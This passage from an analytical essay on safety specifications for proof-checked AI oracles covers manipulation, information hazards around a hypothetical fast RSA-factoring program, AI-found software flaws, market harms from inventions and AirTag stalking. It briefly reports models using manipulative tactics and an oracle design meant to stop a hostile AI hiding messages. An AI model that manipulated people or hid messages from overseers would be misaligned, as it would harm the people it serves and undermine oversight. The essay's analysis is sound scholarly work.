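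On any of these readings, whether the ban applies depends on the listener's decision. Suppose two retired teachers receive the same false warning that a fund will close to new investors tonight. The first panics, moves all their savings into the fund and loses most of the money. The second invests and loses the same amount, but had already decided to invest after a week of careful reading. Only the first teacher made a decision they would not otherwise have made.

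The law can still ban the system that sent the warning, since it is reasonably likely to do such harm to other people. But a regulator would need evidence about how investors respond to false deadlines. The ban is also narrower than Akbulut and colleagues' laboratory definition, which counts an attempt to bypass someone's reasoning as harmful even if it fails.

### Scanlon's argument about the listener's judgement

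In a 1972 essay, *A Theory of Freedom of Expression*, the philosopher T. M. Scanlon argued that some harms caused by speech give the state no reason to restrict it. Suppose a pamphlet convinces someone that robbing a bank is worthwhile, and they rob one. The robbery would not have happened without the pamphlet, but the robber considered its argument and accepted it. Scanlon holds that the robber's own judgement then supersedes the writer's contribution, so the state may punish the robbery but may not use it to justify banning the argument.

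Scanlon's argument rests on the listener's autonomy. Autonomous people see themselves as sovereign in deciding what to believe and in weighing reasons for action. They could not hold that view and also let the state protect them from arguments that might convince them. Because the argument doesn't depend on the speaker's rights, it could apply to text that an AI wrote.

Scanlon's principle applies best to rational persuasion. If a chatbot gives the teacher accurate information about the fund, and the teacher weighs it, invests and loses, the decision was the teacher's own. The principle applies less well to manipulation, which weakens the judgement that is supposed to shift responsibility from the speaker to the listener. A teacher who moves their savings in a panic has had little chance to judge anything. Scanlon accepted exceptions for people whose capacity for rational thought is badly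 diminished.

Deception is harder to classify. Scanlon's principle also covers the harm of coming to believe something false, so on a literal reading it protects some lies. But someone who reasons carefully from an invented record of profits will reach the conclusion its inventor planned, and so has little sovereignty over their own beliefs. In 1979 Scanlon gave up the principle in its original form, partly because it would rule out reasonable laws against deceptive advertising.

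Real conversations rarely fall into just one of these classes. In the DeepMind policy studies, the model that wasn't instructed to manipulate still used manipulative tactics in about one reply in eleven, and it made ordinary arguments in the same conversations. To apply Scanlon's argument, someone would have to find out whether the tactics or the arguments influenced the listener, and the listener may not know.

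The argument concerns what the state may forbid and who is responsible for the harm, so even where it succeeds, the harm still happens. If the reader calmly weighs the accusation about the dog, believes it and attacks the neighbour, the neighbour is hurt just as badly as if the reader had been manipulated. People who choose a safety specification for their own oracle are not restricting anyone's speech, so they can refuse pages that a government would have to allow.

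## Correct information that enables harm

A rule against false and misleading claims would stop an oracle from inventing a record of profits for the retired teacher, but not from telling a burglar the correct combination to a safe. If the oracle also proves that the combination is correct, the answer is more useful to the burglar, who then knows before setting out that the safe will open.

### Information hazards

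In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. This excludes lies and mistakes, and Bostrom also sets aside orders, such as a dictator's "Invade that country!" A slip of paper that orders the demolition crew to fire is therefore not an information hazard in this sense.

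Bostrom names more than twenty kinds of information hazard, including the "spoiler hazard" of learning too early how a story ends. For an oracle that designs things, the kind of information that gets out matters most.

| Kind | What spreads | Example from code-breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Data hazard | Exact details, such as a blueprint | The text of a program that breaks a cipher |
| Idea hazard | A general idea, or the news that something is possible | The news that such a program exists |
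| Attention hazard | Interest in one idea among many that people already know | Sudden talk among experts about one cipher |

Any of these can also be an "enemy hazard", Bostrom's term for information that makes an opponent stronger.

Limiting how many bits an AI can output helps mainly against data hazards. Alice's provability oracle emits a single bit, but if people ask it whether a fast code-breaking program exists and it emits a 1, everyone who hears the result knows that searching for the program is worth the effort. Bostrom similarly argues that showing a nuclear bomb was possible made others more likely to succeed in building one.

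### A fast factoring algorithm

RSA, a common method of encrypting and signing messages, relies on the difficulty of splitting large numbers into primes. The owner of a website picks two secret primes *p* and *q*, and publishes their product *N* and a number *e*. Anyone can encrypt a message, written as a number, by raising it to the power *e*, dividing by *N* and keeping the remainder. To recover the message, the owner raises that remainder to a secret power *d*, divides by *N* and again keeps the remainder. This works if

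*ed* ≡ 1 mod (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1),

which means that *ed* leaves a remainder of 1 on division by (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1). Anyone who can factor *N* can therefore calculate *d* in a moment.

If *p* = 3 and *q* = 11, then *N* = 33. The exponents *e* = 3 and *d* = 7 work because *ed* = 21 is one more than (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1) = 20. The message 4 is encrypted as 31, the remainder when 4³ = 64 is divided by 33. The owner recovers the message by computing 31⁷, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 33. The owner can also sign the message 4 by computing 4⁷, which leaves 16, and anyone can verify the signature by checking that 16³ leaves 4. An eavesdropper who works out that 33 is 3 × 11 can read the owner's messages and sign in the owner's name. Real keys commonly have 2,048 bits, or about 617 digits.

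Suppose someone asks an oracle for a program that splits any non-prime *n*-bit number into two smaller factors in at most 1,000*n*³ steps. The oracle returns one with a valid proof. For a 2,048-bit key, the bound is 8.6 trillion steps, which takes less than 15 minutes at ten billion steps a second.

With the number field sieve, the best published method for ordinary computers, the work grows roughly as

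exp(1.92 ∛(ln *N* · (ln ln *N*)²)).

In September 2026 Eric Lu, of the company Cognition, used it to factor RSA-260, an 862-bit number, with AI agents helping to write and tune the code. Root.cz reported in *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* that Lu put the cost at about $414,000. Scaled up by the formula, the cost for a 2,048-bit key would be nearly $40 quadrillion, hundreds of times the world's annual economic output.

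The oracle's program is a few pages of text. It stores almost no energy and doesn't copy itself. Any cap on bits that allows useful programs will also allow this one.

A ban on leaking secrets doesn't help either. The oracle has never seen anyone's private key, and its program would be the same whatever the keys were, so the mutual information between the keys and the program is zero. In Shannon's sense there was nothing left to leak. Let *K* be the secret factors of a public key *N*. Since *N* has only one pair of prime factors,

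*H*(*K* | *N*) = 0,

and someone who sees *N* has no remaining uncertainty about *K*, only a long calculation to do. Shannon's measure ignores the cost of calculating, and RSA depends on nothing else.

Tegmark and Omohundro list protecting cryptosystems from AI among the well-specified goals that proof-checked code could serve. A proof can show that a program implements RSA correctly, but not that RSA is secure, because nobody has proved that factoring is hard.

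A ban on factoring programs would also have to cover some programs written for other purposes, such as timetabling. The equation *pq* = *N* can be rewritten as a timetabling problem, with rules about which events may share a slot. A program that solved every timetabling problem quickly could therefore factor large numbers quickly too, and a school that asked for the program might not know this.

An online proposal from 2022 describes an oracle that answers through interactive proofs, in which an untrusted prover exchanges messages with a verifier until the verifier is convinced. The design aims to leave the AI no choice of answer, so that it cannot hide a message or a trap. The proposal lists cracking cryptographic systems and finding software vulnerabilities among the clearly possible uses. The design does protect people from a hostile AI's choices, but someone could use a factoring program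 to break encryption and do the same damage even if a perfectly honest AI had produced it.

### What the proof is worth to an attacker

Before investing in an attack, an attacker benefits from proof that the factoring program will work on every key and from knowing how long it will take. Once they have factored a key, they need no proof, because anyone can check the factors by multiplying them.

A proof also saves expert labour. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude had taken about a week to develop a better attack on a weakened version of AES, a standard cipher. Coin Insider's *Top Cryptographers Form Review Group as AI Fuels Security Debate* reports that two researchers then spent nearly a month gaining confidence that the attack was correct. A machine-checked proof could save both researchers and criminals most of that time.

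### Who gets the algorithm first

If defenders get the factoring program first, they can replace RSA before anyone attacks. Once every browser rejects RSA signatures, attackers gain nothing by forging them. Old messages are harder to protect. Many newer connections use RSA only for signatures and agree on an encryption key by another method, so factoring would not decrypt recordings of them. But if RSA protected the key, someone who stored the encrypted traffic years ago could still read it, even after defenders update their software.

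The move would also take years. The US standards institute NIST plans to deprecate today's common RSA keys in 2030 and disallow them in 2035, according to the monitoring website *Is RSA broken?* (2026). To speed up the move, the defenders would have to explain why it is urgent, and a convincing explanation would tell attackers that fast factoring is possible. If each person who knows the secret has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking it in a given month, the chance of a leak that month is about 2 per cent among 21 people, but a leak is almost certain among 10,000 administrators.

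If attackers get the program first, defenders may notice nothing, because a forged signature passes the same check as a real one. Matthew McPherrin demonstrated this harmlessly on Netscape 4.51, a 1999 browser that trusted a certificate authority with a 512-bit key. McPherrin factored the key in about 32 hours on one desktop processor and forged a certificate that the browser accepted, according to the Root.cz article *Starý 512bitový RSA kľúč z Netscape 4.51 padol za 32 hodín*. Attackers with a fast method for 2,048-bit keys could do the same to current browsers, and would have good reason to use it sparingly to avoid suspicion.

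If everyone gets the program at once, attackers can run it the same day, while defenders have to replace keys on billions of devices. But everyone also knows which signatures to distrust, so banks can suspend a service or switch to another method, which they would not do while the attack was secret. Publication probably causes more damage than secret use in the first week, but less over several years.

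### The rumour of November 2026

Something close to the first of these cases happened in November 2026, though the attack turned out to be harmless. On 16 November, Anthropic shared some results on breaking codes with several outside cryptographers, according to the *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) by the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG). CIRG consists of 21 cryptographers who advise on how to disclose a break.

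Rumours soon followed, and on 24 November the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that he had heard many reports that AI labs had found a fast way to factor large numbers. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* (2026), an app developer posted four days later that a lab had cracked 2,048-bit RSA, and Elon Musk replied that he had heard the same from a few people. Germany's cybersecurity agency began an intensive review of the claim, although no lab had claimed such a break, according to Hindustan Times' *German cybersecurity agency examines claim RSA-2048 encryption was cracked* (2026).

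The secret stayed within a small group of experts for two weeks before it came out. Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency executive whom Anthropic had briefed, posted a cryptographic fingerprint of the paper's title, which would later prove that he had known it. *Now It Can Be Told* (Aaronson, 2026) describes how Michael DeBono then used two AI models to guess plausible titles until one matched. From the title alone, cryptographers could tell roughly what Anthropic had found.

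The paper, which Anthropic published on 30 November, describes a quantum algorithm for mathematical problems related to ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two newer standards meant to withstand quantum computers. It does not concern RSA. Anthropic also released a formal version of the main claims in Lean, as Root.cz noted in *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy*, so the attack has a machine-checked proof.

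Even so, no attacker can use the algorithm. CIRG estimates that breaking the weakest versions of the two standards this way would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a number with 302 digits. The algorithm's advantage appears as one dimension of the problem, *n*, grows, but both standards keep *n* at 256 and gain strength by adding components. A proof that an attack is fast for large enough *n* can therefore be correct and of no practical use, unlike the factoring program, which has an explicit limit for real keys. CIRG expects improvements, but doesn't know whether they will reduce the computation needed to attack real systems.

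Bostrom warns that clumsy attempts at secrecy often backfire, since an adversary may infer that a hidden idea is valuable. Here, the secrecy mostly frightened the people it was supposed to protect. The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi asked why Anthropic had allowed an "uncontrolled fear cycle" and left others to reassure the public, according to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026). Aaronson couldn't see why the company had not released the paper as soon as rumours spread, given that the threat was not imminent. Releasing it then seems right for an attack this impractical. But if labs publish harmless results at once and hold back dangerous ones, a lab's silence becomes evidence that it has found something dangerous.

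The scare was also useful because it led the US National Security Agency, on 2 December, to urge an immediate move to post-quantum methods. Experts had recommended this move for years with limited success, as Tom's Hardware points out.

### Finding software flaws and fixing them

Software vulnerabilities provide better data on the competition between attackers and defenders, because AI now finds many of them and both sides can use each one. By 13 November 2026, the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 flaws published that year. Another tracker counted 48,150 in all of 2025, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026). VulnCheck attributes most of the surge to AI.

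Attackers exploit only about 1.4 per cent of published flaws, and that share has held steady, according to Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu'en 2025* (2026). Since the number of published flaws has doubled, the number exploited has roughly doubled too. The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a stricter list of flaws confirmed in attacks. Additions to that list grew by only 37 per cent while published flaws grew by 105 per cent, according to Hinton's *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (2026). By both measures, exploited flaws have not grown faster than published ones, though evidence of an attack can take months to surface.

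Clubic reports that the median time from publishing a flaw to its first exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. If half of the devices still at risk installed the fix every 30 days, about 16 per cent would remain exposed after 80 days, compared with about 6 per cent after 120 days.

Some attacks begin within hours of a flaw's publication. VulnCheck published 14 flaws in a device that controls supermarket refrigeration, and detected the first attempt to exploit one of them an hour and 40 minutes after they appeared in a public database. One flaw lets an attacker take full control with a single request and no password. The manufacturer had stopped issuing fixes in March, so owners could only shield the device from the internet or replace it. Saboteurs had attacked refrigerators in about 700 French supermarkets, and investigators found controllers from the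 same product family among the compromised equipment. VulnCheck attributes the attempts it detected to opportunists unrelated to that sabotage.

Fixing flaws is slower than finding them. In November 2026, VulnCheck reviewed Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by its AI. VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* in Infosecurity Magazine. On that count, about 4 per cent had a fix. Some maintainers can't keep up with the reports. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the file-transfer tool curl, closed its reward programme in January because AI-generated reports were overwhelming the team.

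A published software fix shows attackers where the flaw was but protects only the devices that install it, according to NDTV's *AI Is Finding Software Flaws Faster Than The World Can Fix Them* (2026). A fix can also break things. International Business Times' *'Patchpocalypse'* (2026) reports that the head of the security company Palo Alto Networks partly blamed recent outages at large companies on the side effects of patches and configuration changes.

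AI has made older RSA keys easier to attack without any new factoring algorithm. Sixteen days after Lu's record, Stephen Weis of Anthropic used Claude and idle graphics processors to factor an 896-bit number (Ivezic, 2026, *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*). In November, Google DeepMind's agents found cheaper ways to attack 1,024-bit keys, which some old systems still use (Kovacs, 2026, *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*). Keys of 2,048 bits remain infeasible to attack. Gradual progress like this gives defenders a warning that a sudden answer from an oracle would not.

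### When information falls short of ability

Knowing how to do something is often not enough to do it. Hong and co-authors tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks.

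This is good evidence that access to a chatbot does not turn beginners into competent laboratory workers. It is weaker evidence that AI gives no help, because a trial of this size can miss a fairly large effect. If one person in ten would finish without AI, a trial that split 153 people evenly would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect only if AI raised the success rate to about 28 per cent. The models are also well over a year old, and a chatbot's advice is less reliable than a design with a proof.

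The danger of an information hazard depends on how much work remains for the person who receives the answer. Laboratory work requires practical skill, equipment and patience, which text can't fully supply, while a factoring program needs only a computer and someone to start it. Most information hazards fall between these two. A designer that aims to make its products easy to build and use will tend to reduce the remaining work.

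### The case for openness

The strongest argument for sharing dangerous knowledge is that defenders need it too. In The Block's *Leading cryptography researchers launch group for disclosing cryptographic breaks* (2026), Vinod Vaikuntanathan, a cryptographer at MIT and a member of CIRG, calls it "a must" to have AI models find weaknesses in cryptography before adversaries do. The article also reports a case that supports his view. In July, Anthropic published an attack that its AI had found on HAWK, a signature scheme under review as a future standard, and HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme before it was widely used.

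Failed attacks are also useful. Chris Peikert, another member, wants labs to publish them so that people can judge which schemes deserve trust. Three of the four papers that Anthropic released in November similarly strengthened confidence in a slower family of codes that lacks the structure Anthropic's new algorithm exploits.

Whether a private warning can work depends largely on how many people must act to remove the danger. In October an AI scan found a bug that could crash Bitcoin's main software. Its developers confirmed the bug and released a fix before they announced it, according to Coin Insider. A few programmers could keep the bug secret until the fix was out. A way to break RSA would require almost everyone who runs a server to act, so a private warning would soon become public.

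It also matters whether defenders need the answer. Those deciding whether to adopt ML-KEM need to know about its weaknesses, but they don't need a fast factoring algorithm to decide to leave RSA, since quantum computers already give them a reason. The algorithm would mostly help attackers break in while the move is under way. Bostrom suggests similar reasoning for weapons research, where a country that relies heavily on electronics might choose not to develop weapons that destroy them, because its enemies would gain more from the knowledge. Similarly, people with an oracle can choose not to ask it the question, but this works only as long as nobody else has an oracle that can answer it.

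## Inventions that do harm through markets

A new product can ruin people even if everyone who makes, sells or buys it means well. Suppose someone asks an oracle for a cheap blue dye, and the oracle returns a recipe with a correct proof that the dye stays within every physical limit. The dye is safe to wear, but farmers on the other side of the world who grow a dye plant lose their customers to it.

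An invention can do harm through markets in at least three ways. It can destroy livelihoods when buyers switch to it from what other people sell. It can make harming others more profitable, so that more people choose to do it. And it can take away people's bargaining power when employers and governments no longer need their work. A single cask of a new dye has none of these effects because it is too little to change prices. The effects depend on how much of the dye people buy and who was already selling dye, so nobody can find them by inspecting the dye itself.

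### The arithmetic of a cheaper dye

Suppose growers sell a million units of dye a year at 10 each, and each unit costs them 8 in wages, seed and land. Their surplus is 2 million a year. A factory then offers a synthetic dye at 6. Buyers switch and save 4 million a year. The growers can't match that price without losing money, so they go out of business and lose their 2 million a year. Buyers and growers together are 2 million a year better off.

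In general, let *n* be the number of units, *p* the old price, *c* the growers' cost and *q* the price of the synthetic. If the growers stop, the total changes by

*n*(*p* − *q*) − *n*(*p* − *c*) = *n*(*c* − *q*).

This is positive when *q* is less than *c*, so in this simple market any price low enough to raise the total also forces the growers to stop. If the synthetic sold at 9, the growers could match that price and stay in business with half their surplus. Buyers would gain the 1 million that growers lost, and the total would stay the same.

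The buyers could pay the growers 2 million in compensation and still be 2 million ahead. Economists call such a change a Kaldor–Hicks improvement, even if the buyers never pay. The money also matters differently to the two groups, because a million buyers taking one unit each would save 4 apiece, while a thousand growers would lose 2,000 apiece.

The calculation assumes that the land and workers soon earn as much elsewhere. Suppose instead that 3 of the 8 goes in wages to people who find no other work, and that the growers can't cut those wages. The workers then lose 3 million a year and the growers lose 2 million. Together they lose more than the buyers gain, so the total is 1 million a year lower until the workers find new jobs.

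### Synthetic indigo after 1897

Something close to this happened to indigo, a blue dye that European planters in India extracted from leaves. Between 1880 and 1896, the world's plant indigo was worth an average of 80 million marks a year, as much as the combined turnover of all Europe's coal-tar dye factories, according to *Plantation science* (Kumar, 2007). The German chemist Adolf Baeyer first synthesised indigo in 1878. The company BASF began selling a related product to printers in 1880, but few bought it, partly because it cost twice as much as the natural dye. The planters were safe until chemists found a cheap way to make indigo from naphthalene, a component of coal tar. BASF launched its synthetic indigo in July 1897, and its competitor Hoechst soon followed.

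The factories sold indigotin, the compound that makes the plant dye blue. A limit on energy, copies and bits would therefore have had to pass both dyes or reject both. Planters insisted that theirs was the only real indigo, and one wrote that calling indigotin "indigo" was like calling starch a potato (Kumar, *Plantation Indigo and Synthetic Indigo*, 2016).

Most commercial buyers cared more about the price of the colour. In January 1907, a London broker priced synthetic paste containing 20 per cent indigotin at 9 pence a pound, and natural indigo containing 63 per cent at 36 pence. A pound of indigotin therefore cost 45 pence as synthetic paste and 57 pence as natural indigo. Broad Oak, a leading British printworks, received its first sample of BASF's dye in August 1897, and natural indigo last appears in its records in March 1900.

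Singh's *The Political Economy of Indigo farming in India and Champaran Satyagraha* (2017) gives figures for the decline in trade, in hundredweight (about 51 kilograms). Rajendra Prasad's *Satyagraha in Champaran* gives figures for one district of Bihar, in northern India. The figures for land under indigo across India are less certain because they come from a magazine article, Biswas's *An Appraisal and Perspective of Champaran Satyagraha* (2017), which also gives a much lower number for 1904–05.

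| Measure | Earlier figure | Later figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural indigo in London | 169,523 cwt (1896–97) | 89,750 cwt (1901–02) | Singh |
| Value of that indigo | 43.7 million rupees | 18.5 million rupees | Singh |
| Exports from India | 35,102 cwt (1906–07) | 11,857 cwt (1912–13) | Singh |
| Land under indigo, Champaran | 95,970 acres (1892–97) | 8,100 acres (1914) | Prasad |
| Land under indigo, all India | 1,608,901 acres (1896–97) | 473,757 acres (1904–05) | Biswas |

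Judging by the London figures, the average price fell by about 20 per cent in five years while the quantity nearly halved. According to Macmillan's *Global Trade*, producers in India cut their prices drastically, but this did not save them.

The planters also tried to lower their costs. They opened five research stations between 1898 and 1904 and hired chemists, a bacteriologist and botanists. A variety from Java yielded about 50 per cent more than the local plant, but from 1909 a wilt disease destroyed much of the crop. Natural indigo remained about 35 per cent more expensive than synthetic until the First World War. Many planters reduced their losses by switching to sugar, tobacco and other crops. Others sold their businesses, and in 1906 one large firm offered its last indigo factory for as little as a tenth of its value.

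### Who paid in Champaran

Unlike the growers in the worked example, most of the peasants who grew indigo in Champaran had no surplus to lose. Under the *tinkathia* system, a tenant had to plant indigo on three twentieths of the holding and deliver it to the planter at a fixed price. An official inquiry in 1908 and 1909 found that the crop was unprofitable for the tenants and took up their best land. A cheap synthetic dye should have freed them from growing indigo.

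According to Prasad, the planters made the tenants pay for their release instead. The law normally limited rent increases by private agreement to 12.5 per cent, but in the 1880s planters had obtained an exception for landlords who released a tenant from a duty to grow a particular crop. Between 1912 and 1914, officials registered 30,710 agreements that raised rents in the district by an average of about 60 per cent. When the war cut off German dye and indigo became profitable again, planters put tenants back to growing it.

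The planters claimed that the tenants had agreed gladly. Prasad, who helped Mohandas Gandhi investigate the complaints in 1917 and later became India's first president, sided with the tenants. But his book quotes a district judge who concluded in 1915 that one factory had stopped tenants from cultivating their land until they signed.

A proof in 1897 that synthetic indigo would leave these tenants no worse off would have required a world model that included an exception in the Bengal Tenancy Act. The planters' potential losses depended on the price of dye, and their power over the tenants largely determined who bore those losses.

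### The cotton gin and the return on slavery

An invention can also increase a harm by making it more profitable. In 1793 the American inventor Eli Whitney developed a saw gin, a machine whose teeth pull cotton fibre away from the seeds. The cotton that grew best in most of the American South had fuzzy seeds that clung to the fibre, and removing them by hand took a lot of work.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an enslaved worker grows cotton that sells for 100 a year. Cleaning it by hand costs 70 and the worker's upkeep costs 40, so the slaveholder loses 10. If a cotton gin cleans it for 10, the slaveholder makes 50. Even if more planters then grow cotton and the price falls to 80, the slaveholder still makes 30. The gin saved labour in cleaning, but people still had to plant and pick the cotton by hand, so making cotton more profitable increased the demand for their labour.

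US censuses counted about 700,000 enslaved people in 1790 and nearly 4 million in 1860. *Productivity Growth and the Regional Dynamics of Antebellum Southern Development* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2010) reports that cotton output grew about sixty-fold between 1800 and 1860. *Biological Innovation and Productivity Growth in the Antebellum Cotton Economy* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2008) reports that the real price of cotton fell by 0.5 per cent a year over the same period. The real price of a male slave of prime working age rose by 1.9 per cent a year from 1804, nearly tripling by 1860. Buyers paid more for a person because they expected that person's forced labour to earn more.

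Historians disagree about how much of this to attribute to the gin. Slavery was already widespread before 1793, and Britain's new spinning machines created much of the demand for cotton. Olmstead and Rhode cite the historian Angela Lakwete, who made a strong case that cleaning cotton was less of a bottleneck than is usually claimed. In their own research, which used records from 142 plantations, they found that the amount of cotton an enslaved person picked in a day roughly quadrupled between 1801 and 1862. They attribute most of the increase to new varieties that were easier to pick, many of them bred from seeds that a planter brought from Mexico in 1806.

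Edward Baptist used the same finding in *The Half Has Never Been Told* (2014) but attributed the increase mainly to torture, with overseers raising each person's quota and whipping those who fell short. Olmstead rejected this use of the data in a set of reviews that Murray (2015) introduced. The two explanations are partly compatible, because a slaveholder could use violence to make people pick an easier plant as fast as possible. Olmstead and Rhode also attribute about half of the rise in output per worker to moving labour between regions, largely to newer cotton lands further west. For enslaved people, this often meant being sold and permanently separated from their families.

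Olmstead and Rhode note that many historians rank the Mexican cottons alongside Whitney's gin in importance. A seed looks even less dangerous than a gin. A proof that compared the world with and without either invention would have to settle a question that historians still dispute, even though they have the plantation records.

Economic surplus is also a misleading measure of the cotton gin's effects. It includes the gains to people who buy cloth and planters who sell cotton, but it includes enslaved people only through the cost of their upkeep, so total surplus can rise while more people live in slavery.

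### When others no longer need a person's work

People can often get better treatment by threatening to stop working. If a machine can do a day's work for $5, an employer has little reason to pay anyone more than $5 for it, and a strike costs the employer at most $5 per worker per day. A worker who needs $8 a day to live can then get a job only at a wage too low to live on. People can still have a comparative advantage in some tasks even if machines are better at everything, but those tasks may not pay enough to live on.

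*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) extends this reasoning from wages to whole societies. Economies, governments and cultures have served human interests partly because they could not function without people. Companies needed workers and customers, and governments needed taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI takes over more of these roles, the people in charge have less reason to consider everyone else. The effects can reinforce one another, since AI owners can use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion. Each decision to replace a person may still be sensible for the decision-maker, who would otherwise lose to a competitor. Kulveit and colleagues argue that incremental AI progress could lead to an existential catastrophe in this way, even without hostile AI or a sudden leap in its abilities.

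The indigo planters, by contrast, could move into sugar and still had influence in government. Buyers who gain from an invention can compensate those who lose, but people without bargaining power may have no way to insist that they do.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) presents a related risk model for the economic part of the argument, in which AI becomes capable and widespread, displaces people from paid jobs, and leaves them unable to afford basic necessities.

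*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) identifies an assumption behind scenarios like those of Kulveit and colleagues and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, that AI keeps advancing without interruption while people gradually lose power. This assumption is open to doubt, because people who are losing their incomes still have votes for some time and could use them to tax AI or slow its adoption. Unrest or a financial crisis could also interrupt the investment that AI progress depends on.

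Another objection is that people can have power without working. A retired shareholder has savings, a vote and the protection of the courts. If AI systems reliably did what their owners asked, and ownership were widespread, most people might be in the same position. But governments would have to keep enforcing property rights and counting votes, and Kulveit and colleagues doubt that they would do this for people they no longer needed.

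Oil-rich states are an imperfect test, because their governments can raise money without relying much on their citizens' work. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) found that oil wealth tends to go with less democratic government. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2011) followed countries over a longer period and found no such effect. Norway was an established democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive when a government gains other sources of money, although even Norway still needs most of its citizens to work.

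### Losses from fair competition

Someone could object that a safety requirement should not prevent most of these losses. In *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill observed that people who succeed in a crowded profession or a competitive examination gain from others' disappointment. He held that the losers have no right to be protected from that disappointment unless the winner used force, fraud or treachery.

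Economists make a similar distinction between two kinds of side effect. If a factory's smoke dirties the washing at a nearby laundry, the extra soap and labour needed to wash it again are a real cost to society. If a second laundry opens and draws away customers by charging less, the first loses income, but the customers gain from the lower price. The lost income is a pecuniary externality, an effect on others that works only through prices. In a well-functioning competitive market, such effects are no reason to think that resources are being wasted.

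This is a good answer to most claims about lost livelihoods. A rule that no one may lose income would have banned synthetic indigo. It would also have banned the Java plant, because planters who grew it could undersell those who didn't. The same rule would ban nearly every useful invention an oracle could offer.

The economists' argument has limits. Bruce Greenwald and Joseph Stiglitz showed in *Externalities in Economies with Imperfect Information and Incomplete Markets* (1986) that effects through prices can make an economy less efficient when, for example, people can't insure against important risks. A dye grower usually can't buy insurance against a chemist's discovery. Mill also wrote in *Principles of Political Economy* (1848) that lawmakers had no more legitimate concern than the interests of workers displaced by new machinery, and that governments should slow the change if it came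 too fast.

Mill's principle does not excuse slavery that an invention has made more profitable. Slaveholders relied on force, which Mill expressly excluded, and enslaved people were not competitors who had lost a fair contest. His exception for force also covers planters who coerced tenants into paying higher rents.

The principle also doesn't settle the argument about bargaining power. Every sale that leads to gradual disempowerment could be free of force and fraud. But Mill assumed that society would protect the losers from both, and people nobody needs may be unable to make their government do so.

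Even a requirement aimed only at slavery or disempowerment would be hard to apply to a design, because the harm depends on laws, ownership and other people's choices. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* concludes that much of the work of addressing gradual loss of control would have to happen downstream, by managing how AI enters society and making sure people's needs are met. In 1918, 21 years after BASF launched its dye, a law gave the Champaran tenants relief by abolishing the *tinkathia* system, without restricting the dye.

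## Devices that invite dangerous use

Synthetic indigo ruined growers only because huge numbers of buyers switched to it. Some devices do harm even with a single buyer, because they make a harmful act easier, cheaper or harder to trace. Others protect their owners so well that they start taking risks they used to avoid. In both cases the device can work perfectly and stay within every physical safety limit.

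### A tracker with two matches' worth of energy

Apple's AirTag, on sale since April 2021, is a coin-sized tag that people attach to keys or luggage to help find them. Its battery holds roughly 2 kilojoules, about what two burning matches release, and lasts about a year. The tag does not copy itself. It broadcasts around 30 bytes every couple of seconds over Bluetooth, a short-range radio. When a stranger's iPhone picks up the signal, the phone sends Apple an encrypted report of its own position, which only the tag's owner can read.

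Even a limit on information flow that specifically covered location would not exclude the AirTag. The tag never works out its own position; nearby phones supply it. The tag sends the same signal from its owner's suitcase as from under the seat of someone else's car. The signal therefore satisfies noninterference when location is the secret, because location makes no difference to what the tag sends.

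Someone who hides a tracking tag in a former partner's car uses it the same way a traveller uses one to find a suitcase. *I Tag, You Tag, Everybody Tags!* (2023) reports tests of AirTags and Samsung's SmartTags, which could locate half of a person's movements to within 10 metres after a one-hour delay. Tracking someone in real time was less practical because locating them to within 100 metres usually took at least 10 minutes.

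A simple model from the economics of crime shows what such a device changes. A calculating wrongdoer acts if

*g* > *c* + *pL*,

where *g* is what the act is worth to them, *c* is what it costs, *p* is the chance of getting caught and *L* is what they lose if that happens. Suppose a thief would gain 1,000 by learning where an expensive car spends the night. Following the car takes 800 worth of time and carries a 10 per cent chance of a 5,000 penalty, so the total cost is 1,300 and the thief gives up. If a $29 tag cuts the chance of getting caught to 5 per cent, the total is 279 and the thief goes ahead. Thieves have in fact planted tags on cars to find out where the owners park. The model fits stalkers less well, because many of them act from obsession and ignore the costs.

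Nobody knows how many people have used AirTags for stalking. Two women who sued Apple in Michigan in August 2026 allege that the company received over 40,000 stalking reports between April 2021 and April 2024, but CBS News could not verify the figure (*Michigan lawsuit alleges Apple has failed to "adequately protect" people*). *Please Unstalk Me* (Heinrich et al., 2024) surveyed 5,253 people, of whom 19 per cent had experienced stalking and 8.5 per cent had been victims of location tracking. It also analysed data from 14,739 users of AirGuard, an independent tracker-detection app, and found that AirTags were the most common kind of tracker. The app sends about 1,400 alarms a day, but an alarm does not prove stalking, since the tag may belong to a friend in the same car.

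### Alerts that arrive after the stalker has the address

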